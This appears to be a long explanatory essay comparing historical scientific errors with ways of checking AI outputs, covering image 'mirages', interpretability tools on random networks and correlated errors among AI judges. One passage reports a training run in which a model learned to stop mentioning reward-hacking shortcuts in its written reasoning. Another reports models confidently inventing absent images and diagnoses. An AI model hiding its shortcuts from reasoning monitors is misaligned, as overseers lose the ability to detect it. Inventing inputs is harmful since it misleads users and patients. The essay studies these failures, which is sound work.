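| Laboratories that agree | Probability if errors are separate | Probability if they may share an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.526 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.526 |

After three laboratories agree, coincidence is so unlikely that it hardly matters. The result is then either a real effect, which had a probability of 0.1 at the start, or a shared artefact, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The next laboratory would agree in either case, so the probability that the effect is real stays at 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, however many laboratories join in. The same limit applies to AI models that share a fault.

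Now suppose someone runs a blank test that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. After three laboratories, the odds are about 1.11 to 1 in favour of a real effect. If the reading disappears when the experimenter removes the supposed cause, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the probability becomes about 0.95. If the reading stays, the odds fall by the same factor and the probability drops to about 0.06. A fourth laboratory that uses a different method, and so cannot share the artefact, would help almost as much. A positive result would raise the probability to about 0.95, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.10.

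The limit depends heavily on how likely a shared artefact is, which people seldom know. Agreement can raise the probability to at most 0.92 if that chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, and to at most 0.27 if it is 30 per cent. A blank test also has to remove the right thing. BICEP2's subtracted maps could reveal faults in the telescope, but not dust in the sky.

### Langmuir's symptoms

Irving Langmuir, an American chemist who had won a Nobel Prize, thought scientists could often recognise an illusory effect from the way its supporters describe and defend it, which would save time. In a talk at General Electric's research laboratory in December 1953, transcribed as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), he described pathological science as "the science of things that aren't so", meaning cases in which honest researchers fool themselves.

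Irving Langmuir helped to expose an illusory result in 1929. Bergen Davis, a physicist at Columbia University, and his colleague Barnes had sent a beam of electrons alongside alpha particles, which are helium nuclei. They reported that about 80 per cent of the alpha particles captured an electron whenever the accelerating voltage had one of several exact values. A change of a hundredth of a volt made the effect vanish. The values matched the energy levels in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. But Davis said that the electron current made no difference, and that the effect survived with the electron source at room temperature, when it would give off almost no electrons.

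Langmuir and a colleague, Hewlett, went to see the experiment. Barnes sat in a dark room and counted faint flashes on a screen while an assistant named Hull set the voltage. Langmuir quietly gave Hull a list of times to switch the voltage on and off. At first Barnes's counts followed the list. Then Langmuir realised that Hull sat back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, and that Barnes could see him. He told Hull to look busy all the time. About half of Barnes's next twelve readings were right, as expected from guessing. Barnes immediately suggested that gas in the tube was the cause. Davis presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway, but in 1931 he and Barnes reported that they could not reproduce it and that the power of suggestion might have influenced the counts.

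From this affair, N-rays and the "mitogenetic rays" that onion roots supposedly gave off, Langmuir drew six symptoms:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes many measurements to show because its statistical significance is so low.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
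5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. The proportion of supporters rises to about half and then gradually falls to nothing.

A fair test of Langmuir's list needs cases he did not use to make it. The canals of Mars show most of the symptoms, with faint markings, detailed maps and a theory about Martian engineers. Weber's waves show the second symptom and arguably the fifth. Polywater fits less well, because people could see the liquid and its spectrum was strong. So does OPERA, whose result was statistically strong and whose team proposed no theory and found the fault itself.

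The list works least well when a wrong reading agrees with a respected theory. The markings on Mercury and the spectrum of Sirius B were hard to make out, but no one had to invent a fantastic theory or answer many critics. Mesosomes were easy to see. Yet all three errors lasted for decades. Even N-rays do not fit the sixth symptom well, since 71 per cent of the papers in Stradling's survey supported them.

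Real discoveries can show the symptoms too. After the talk, a listener said that the criteria would apply very well to relativity, whose supporters had measured tiny shifts in the positions of stars near the Sun. Relativity predicted a shift of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. During the 1919 eclipse, two instruments gave about 2.0 and 1.6. A third gave about 0.9, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. The eclipse work therefore showed several of the symptoms, since it combined a faint effect, a strange theory and a reason for discounting the result that did not fit.

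Langmuir replied that he did not want to depend on any single symptom, and that time is the real test. Early reports that X-rays were waves had also looked doubtful, he said, but within three or four years physicists were measuring their wavelengths precisely. He admitted that nobody can apply this test while a dispute is going on. The errors about Mercury and Sirius B also took a long time to come to light.

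His example of X-rays suggests it is more useful to ask whether an effect becomes clearer as the instruments improve. The canals broke up in a larger telescope, and detectors more sensitive than Weber's found nothing. But OPERA's neutrinos still appeared to arrive early when CERN sent shorter bursts, and a newer telescope confirmed BICEP2's pattern. Better instruments tend to remove errors caused by chance or by details that are hard to perceive, but they may not remove systematic errors or mistakes about a signal's source.

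Henry Bauer, a retired chemistry professor who has written about disputed science, thinks scientists should drop the term "pathological science". In a passage that a reader posted on Skepticblog (2012), he objects that Langmuir never tried to show that the symptoms are always present or that any of them is enough for a diagnosis, and that a lot of admired research has at least one. Another comment on the blog gives the example of Newton, some of whose contemporaries dismissed gravity as "occult", which is close to the fourth symptom. In *Anomalistics, Pseudo-Science, Junk Science, Denialism*, Bauer (2014) argued that no formula separates good science from bad in every case. He is right that nobody can diagnose an error from the list, and Langmuir partly conceded this when he declined to rely on any one symptom. Scientists can still use the list to help decide which claims to test blind first.

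Others have found the concept of pathological science more useful than Bauer does. Center for Inquiry (1993) called cold fusion, the 1989 claim by the electrochemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory apparatus, a textbook example. Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* instead attributes such errors to scientists leaving their own field without learning enough about another. On this view, Pons and Fleischmann should have asked physicists what neutrons or gamma rays to expect. That may explain cold fusion, but it doesn't explain the errors of Adams, who was an expert in stellar spectra, or Schiaparelli, who had spent years observing planets.

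### What a list of failures cannot show

Interventions and new instruments settled seven of the eleven cases, but that fraction doesn't measure how often they work, because all eleven are errors that somebody eventually exposed. To find out how often a blank test works, we would need to know about every time someone ran one on a false reading, including the times it missed the error. We would also need to know how often such tests wrongly reject something real.

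Several checks, including BICEP2's subtracted maps and OPERA's shorter bursts, missed errors in these cases. The list leaves out mistakes that researchers caught before publishing, which may be most mistakes, and those that nobody has caught yet. The 1913 Death Valley temperature record may be an uncaught mistake.

A blinded known-answer test can also give a misleading result. In 1927 Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, began reporting that he could identify chemicals by a tiny delay in their effect on polarised light in a magnetic field. The observer had to judge when a faint light was dimmest. Allison claimed to detect substances at extremely low concentrations and to have found new elements. The chemist Wendell Latimer announced that he had used the method to detect a heavy form of hydrogen, but later told Langmuir that he could never repeat the work.

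Yet in December 1930 a chemist gave Allison twelve samples labelled only with numbers, and he and two assistants identified all of them correctly in three hours. Nobody could do that by guessing, so either Allison could detect something or he got the information in another way, as Barnes did when Hull sat back in his chair. Langmuir had no explanation. He concluded that the effect was not real because nothing had come of it, but a lack of later results is much weaker evidence than a failed blind test.

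The psychologist Ray Hyman, also writing in Zetetic Scholar, wanted to widen Langmuir's category to include cases where scientists wrongly insisted that something was not real. His examples include meteorites and the cause of childbed fever. None of the eleven cases is a mistake of this kind, so they make suspicion look safer than it is. Hyman also distinguished between discrediting a claim and disproving it. He argued that critics who rely on ridicule may be right, but nobody learns what went wrong. He thought scientists hear mostly about their predecessors' successes, which makes them too confident that they could not be fooled.

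Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. In 1903 nobody could be sure that Lummer's account of the eye explained what Blondlot was seeing. Talrose's analysis of polywater looks decisive now, but few chemists outside the Soviet Union probably read it. Retelling distorts the evidence further, and even Langmuir repeated the legend that Wood pocketed the prism.

To learn how often scientists are wrong, it is better to choose measurements without regard to whether they failed. Henrion and Fischhoff's study of physical constants came closer to this, but it did not compare ways of catching mistakes.

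### Kaufmann's electrons

In most of these cases, people trusted a wrong reading for too long. Walter Kaufmann's measurements of the electron show the opposite danger, since anyone who trusted them would have rejected a correct theory. Kaufmann was a careful experimenter, and in 1903 he had been one of the first to report that he could not see N-rays.

Physicists expected an electron to become harder to deflect as it approached the speed of light, as if its mass had increased. How much the mass increased was supposed to depend on what electrons were like. Max Abraham pictured a rigid sphere. Hendrik Lorentz pictured a sphere that flattens in the direction of motion, and his formula for the increase was 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the electron's speed and c is the speed of light. Einstein's theory of relativity gave the same formula in 1905 without assuming anything about the electron's shape.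 Alfred Bucherer proposed an electron that changes shape but keeps its volume. For a force at right angles to the motion, their formulas give these masses, as multiples of the mass at rest:

| Speed as a fraction of light's | Abraham | Lorentz and Einstein | Bucherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.29 | 1.74 |

The theories differ clearly only at very high speeds, so Kaufmann used electrons from radium, some of which travel at about 0.9 times the speed of light. *Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019) describes how he sent them through electric and magnetic fields onto a photographic plate, inside a flask with the air pumped out. Electrons of different speeds landed at different points and formed a curve, from which he could work out how their mass changed with speed. He analysed the data in three ways, and the formula of Lorentz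 and Einstein fitted the data worst each time. In 1906 he concluded that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

Max Planck, who favoured relativity, reanalysed the data. According to Weinstein (2012), in *Variation of Mass with Velocity*, Planck found nothing seriously wrong with Kaufmann's interpretation but did not think it settled the matter. At a meeting in Stuttgart that September, Kaufmann said neither theory matched the data, but Lorentz's was too far off for errors of observation to explain, unless there was some fundamental mistake. Planck replied that a smaller deviation did not make Abraham's theory the better one. Kaufmann later calculated whether ions produced by the rays in the remaining gas could have distorted his electric field, and found the field was almost perfectly even.

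Einstein accepted in 1907 that the rival theories fitted the curve much better than his own. He wrote that the disagreement might come from an unrecognised error or from a fault in the foundations of relativity, and that only more varied observations could decide. But he thought the rival theories were probably wrong, because their assumptions about the electron did not follow from any theory that covered a wider range of phenomena.

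This could be taken for the fifth symptom on Langmuir's list, since Einstein suggested an error he could not identify. Deryagin, too, had trusted his theory over other people's measurements. But Einstein allowed that his theory might be at fault, and said what kind of evidence was missing. Still, a neutral physicist in 1907 had good reason to lower their confidence in relativity, even though we now know it was right.

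Bucherer repeated the test in 1908 with a better instrument. He passed the electrons through a very narrow gap between charged plates in a magnetic field. The electric and magnetic forces cancelled only for electrons of a particular speed, so he could select the speed before measuring the deflection. His results supported Lorentz and Einstein. In a letter to Einstein, Bucherer said that he had "definitively disproved" his own principle and that Kaufmann's apparatus had a great many sources of error.

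The usual pattern is that a better instrument decides the matter. Kaufmann's case fits it less well than it seems to, because Bucherer's experiment was less decisive than he thought. The physicist Adolf Bestelmeyer argued that stray electrons could have distorted the results. In 1938 critics concluded that neither Kaufmann's experiments nor Bucherer's had been good enough to distinguish between the theories, and the first electron-deflection experiment with enough precision came in 1940. Most physicists had accepted the formula long before, partly because it explained fine details in the spectrum of hydrogen.

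The historian Michel Janssen suspects that theory, more than the deflection experiments, eventually won them over. Potters replies that experiments also played an important part. If Janssen is right, theory not only raised suspicion here but also protected a correct idea from a careful but mistaken measurement. Similar confidence in theory had helped keep Mercury's 88-day rotation in the almanacs.

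## Do AI outputs change when the evidence is taken away?

Testing a reading by removing its supposed cause is often hard. Wood had to remove the prism in the dark, and no one could run such a test on Mars. With an AI system, it can be as simple as not attaching a file. Researchers have run these blank tests on AI models' outputs about images and on readings from tools that examine the inside of a model. In both cases, much of the reading often remained.

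### Questions about missing images

Vision-language models are AI systems that take in pictures as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and number plates. They sent the questions to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no images and no hint that anything was missing. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60 per cent of the time.

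Asadi and colleagues call such a response, in which the model invents the input itself, a mirage. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it received. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked about an object in the sky, one model described the Moon, another Saturn, and a third Mars, with dark markings and a polar cap. Comparing several models' answers would have exposed these errors, but not any that all the models shared.

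Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models then produced them 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The companies' ordinary chat products detected the missing image more often than the versions that programmers use. But adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one brought the mirages back.

The mirage rate itself comes from an AI, GPT-5, which counted a response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. That rule would also count confident answers that described no image, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The examples still clearly show that the behaviour is real.

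When AI invented medical images, they often showed disease. The researchers told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and photographs of moles. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common results, but they were outnumbered by diseases as a whole, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asking for a diagnosis may have encouraged the model to name a disease, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a cancer diagnosis instead of an error message.

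### How much of the score came from the images?

Developers usually measure how well a model interprets images with a benchmark, a known-answer test made up of standard questions with recorded answers. Like Fred Allison's test with twelve samples, a benchmark can be passed for the wrong reason. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were removed.

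Part of that is luck, since a random guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. The paper also gives counts for three models on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). Random guessing would score about 20 per cent on the first two and 25 per cent on the third. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without an image.

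| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | With images, on the remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
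| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

By these counts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 63 to 75 per cent of their accuracy, but Gemini-3-Pro kept 47 to 55 per cent. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 without images and gained 36.7 from them, which contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark. The two sets of figures may come from separate runs. Either way, all three models scored well above chance on questions about images they were not given.

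To see how far text alone could go, the researchers took Qwen-2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new test questions, it beat all the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

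This is evidence about the benchmark, not about radiology. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and could learn which answers tended to go with which wording. The radiologists had not practiced on such questions. The model would be useless to a patient, because two people with different X-rays and the same question would get the same answer.

### Mirages and guesses

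Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of leaving an image out. In the first, GPT-5.1 received only the usual instructions, which referred to an image. In the second, it was also told that the image was gone and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower with this warning on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the warning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

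The researchers infer that a model in "mirage mode" exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when it guesses openly. That is possible, but they tested only one model with one wording, and the warning may instead have made it more cautious. They say they have not identified the mechanism.

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess the answers. Whatever the mechanism, this probably misses some of those questions. Chadwick avoided the same problem by keeping Pettersson's assistants blind to the test conditions.

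### When an image is present

A mirage shows that a confident description does not prove the model received an image. Whether models ignore the images they do receive is a separate question. These findings do not show that they do, and Asadi and colleagues say they make no such claim.

The last column of the table shows how the models did with images on the questions that none of them had answered correctly without images. On MMMU-Pro, they answered 67 to 73 per cent of these questions correctly, far more than lucky second guesses would explain, so the images must have helped. On MicroVQA, their scores were close to random guessing. The remaining questions may be unusually hard, but there is little sign that the models got much from the microscope images. A model can therefore depend on images in one field and hardly at all in another.

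In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages when the image was present. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image mirage-like if it agreed with the answer given without it and used similar words, and not mirage-like if the model had said it could not answer without the image. They also reworded the questions, because a small change in wording sometimes moved a response from one group to the other even though the image and the meaning stayed the same.

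They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). On the reworded pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, a basic probe using the main stream of activations was right up to 75 per cent of the time for Ovis and 72 per cent for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the response usually did worse, but sometimes only slightly. On one medical benchmark, it was right 67 per cent of the time for Ovis, compared with 68 per cent for the probe.

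A second type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was right 96 to 97 per cent of the time on radiology questions. The labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image, which makes this accuracy less impressive.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In "textual bias", the model can get the answer from the question alone. In a "spurious image", it behaves as if it had formed a false picture internally. Their main evidence is that 98 per cent of the mirage-like answers in radiology were to questions that a person could not answer from the text, compared with 50 to 58 per cent on the other two benchmarks. If they are right, removing questions that can be answered from the text will prevent only the first kind.

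They present this as a hypothesis and describe their central finding as correlational. Another weakness is that the labels can misclassify a model that did use the image. If a question makes pneumonia likely and the X-ray does show pneumonia, a model that examined the X-ray carefully would give the same answer with and without it, and would be labeled mirage-like.

A stricter test swaps the image for a different one. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples, some with unrelated or blank images, and found mirage rates of 57 to 75 per cent. When they used a separate image-recognition model to check whether the picture matched the question before releasing an answer, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent.

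*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an attempt to train models out of this fault. The models saw each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the right kind and a wrong image of another kind, and were trained to decline in the last three cases. Across ten base models, mirage rates fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and those that remained came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained models also declined to answer some questions that came with the right image.

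It makes sense that the plausible wrong image was the hardest case, because a model can learn to spot a blank without learning to use what is in a picture. A good score on blanks is therefore weak evidence about the risk of mixing up two patients. The commercial models named in *Mirage* are no longer the newest, and their successors may do better or worse. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

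### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Researchers also try to check AI systems by reading their activations directly, but the tools for this can produce artefacts. The standard warning comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

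The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each that depends on blood oxygen. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. At the threshold this study used, a voxel would look active by chance about once in 1,000 tests. The analysis found 16 active voxels, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

The mistake was to apply that threshold to 8,064 voxels at once, when about eight should pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97 per cent. Sixteen voxels passed, but false alarms tend to come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software blurs them together.

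The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5 per cent, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of about one in 160,000. Bennett and colleagues used two less severe corrections. No active voxels remained under either, even when they relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

Neuroscientists already knew about such corrections, and all the main software packages included them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked 490 brain-imaging papers published in five journals in 2008 and found that about 29 per cent had not used a correction. Those papers may still have been right, but readers could not tell how many of their results were due to chance.

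### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A neural network gets its abilities from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing them with random numbers removes those abilities, which gives researchers the equivalent of a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard tools still returned plausible explanations when applied to such networks. It adds an example using BERT, a well-known language model, with every weight randomized.

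The example used 300 sentences from favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A search through the random network's activations found many that correlated with whether the review was favourable. This was the same error as in the salmon study, and correcting for the number of tests should remove it. But a probe trained on the activations also distinguished favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance, and the correction does not remove that result.

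The probe succeeded because the words still entered the network. Random weights scramble the words without erasing them, so a probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with praise even though the network has not learned to recognize it. An experimenter who compared the probe only with random guessing would wrongly conclude that the network understood the reviews.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on, say, 100 copies with different random weights and counts how many do at least as well as the probe on the real network. If that number is *k*, then

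p = (1 + *k*) / (100 + 1)

The result meets the usual threshold of 0.05 only if no more than four of the random copies match the real network. Even 20 copies are enough for a rough test, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048.

With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none beat the randomised copies by enough to pass the new test. The later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed.

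Some results pass the test. In a third experiment, the probe was used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. The model's initial codes for words, before any further processing, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, they accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than that, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its word codes, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

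### Labels for features that training did not create

Sparse autoencoders have been among the most popular tools for reading language models. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

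Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the z's are zero at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one idea.

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so researchers use another language model to label them. This model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. A score of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect.

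Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially for larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the network received no consistent information about the words.

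Some of the labels described an idea when the feature had only picked out a string of letters. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the word "trainers", and its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". But its three strongest examples were about tennis club staff, medical simulators and Asics shoes. In another such network, a feature for "Stark" was active on Tony Stark, Starkville and a lighting company. Its label described people or entities with authority over something.

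Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had not shown. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract ideas, while in the random models they were mostly active on only one or a few. The researchers stress that autoencoders may still find real learned features in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to show it. They also note more favorable earlier results, in which the scores separated trained from random networks in small one-layer models, and autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

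Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the network. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only slightly from where they started, and applied it to real language models. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

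They also tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover known features from artificial activations, which they had built from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which would normally look respectable. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. In this test, a good fit to the data did not show that the features were right. The failure is not inevitable, because the best type recovered 99.9 per cent when every feature was equally common. Real activations may also differ from the artificial ones.

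### Is beating a random network enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with random networks "a low bar". A tool that passes has found something that training produced, but several incompatible explanations may pass equally well.

In the paper's small example, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either A or B is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still equals X, and concludes that the output comes from A. Another switches off A and concludes that it comes from B. Both explanations fit perfectly, and neither is simpler than the other.

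An intervention can settle this case. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 contradicts the other claim. But this works because we know how the network is built. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, with its uncertainty, and state what they were trying to explain.

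According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results with random networks but thought the automatic labelling explained part of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) supports this. It varied the texts, the choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels, and these choices affected the scores more than differences between the autoencoders did. This defends the autoencoders but weakens the scores that researchers had used as evidence that the autoencoders worked.

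Heap and colleagues mention another defence, which is that the autoencoder may be reading the random network correctly. Even random weights preserve some of the structure of language, so a feature that is active on "trainers" really is there. On this view, the mistake is treating the feature as something the network learned, much as the BICEP2 team detected a real pattern but mistook its source. That seems right for single-word features, but it means researchers cannot use a tool to show what a network has learned unless they also run it on an untrained network.

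Christopher Potts offers a more general defence in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. Biologists are not discouraged by the harder task. Researchers can also copy a network, randomise it and change any part of it, which makes blank tests far easier than they were for the users of electron microscopes. But they still need a way to decide which of the billions of parts to change.

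## Which ways of trusting AI outputs are the most dangerous?

The most dangerous mistakes in trusting AI outputs are those that theory, intervention and replication all tend to miss. By that measure, the worst is trusting a reading that training has altered, because training can remove the warning sign without fixing the fault. The next worst is counting agreement between models as replication. It is easier to catch an output that does not depend on its supposed evidence, because withholding an image or randomising a network's weights can reveal this. The table ranks five mistakes from hardest to easiest to catch.

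| Mistake | Theory | Intervention | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a reading that training has altered | Misleads, because the reading used to be informative | Works only with a second way to measure the behaviour | Fails, because every copy of the model has had the same training |
| Counting agreement between models as replication | Seldom predicts which errors models share | Works where the tester knows the answers | Is the mistake itself |
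| Relying on a contaminated source | Helps if the claim is implausible | Works if someone follows the claim to its origin | Fails if the systems share the source |
| User and system confirming each other | Works if the user asks an expert | Works if a fresh system does not know what the user hopes for | Works if outsiders try |
| Taking fluent argument for evidence | Works for experts | Works if someone compares the text with the data | Works |

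The order reflects a judgement about how easily each mistake escapes notice, not how often people make it or how much harm it does. The last mistake may well be the most common.

### Readings that training has altered

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a model taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. This works if models usually write down what they are about to do. Google (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run that made the model less likely to do so. During the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

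Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the training had gone well. Training changes a model until its score improves, and the score can improve either because the behaviour has changed or because the test no longer detects it. In the historical cases, the target did not adapt to the test; the impurities in polywater, for example, did not become harder to find because Rousseau was looking for them.

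Repeating the test on more copies of the model would not have helped. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could detect them without relying on the model's account. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident was a single run and not a planned experiment, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

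### Agreement between models

People who doubt one model's answer often ask another. Developers do the same on a large scale, with panels of AI "judges" that grade other models' work. The calculation for laboratories that may share an artefact showed that agreement between them can soon stop adding evidence. Researchers have measured how much error AI models share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would give 33 per cent. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly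 known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

These models are now old. Random choice is also an imperfect baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as students who have never met make the same mistake on a trick question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models against a baseline that reflects how attractive each wrong answer is to models in general. This matters for explaining why models fail together, but it matters less for deciding whether to believe an answer, since agreement on a tempting mistake is misleading whatever the cause.

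#### How many opinions is a panel worth?

If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

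When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they agreed. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's overall accuracy was only 72 per cent. The test counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

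*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. The table gives the results on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge (%) | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
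| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All eleven | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

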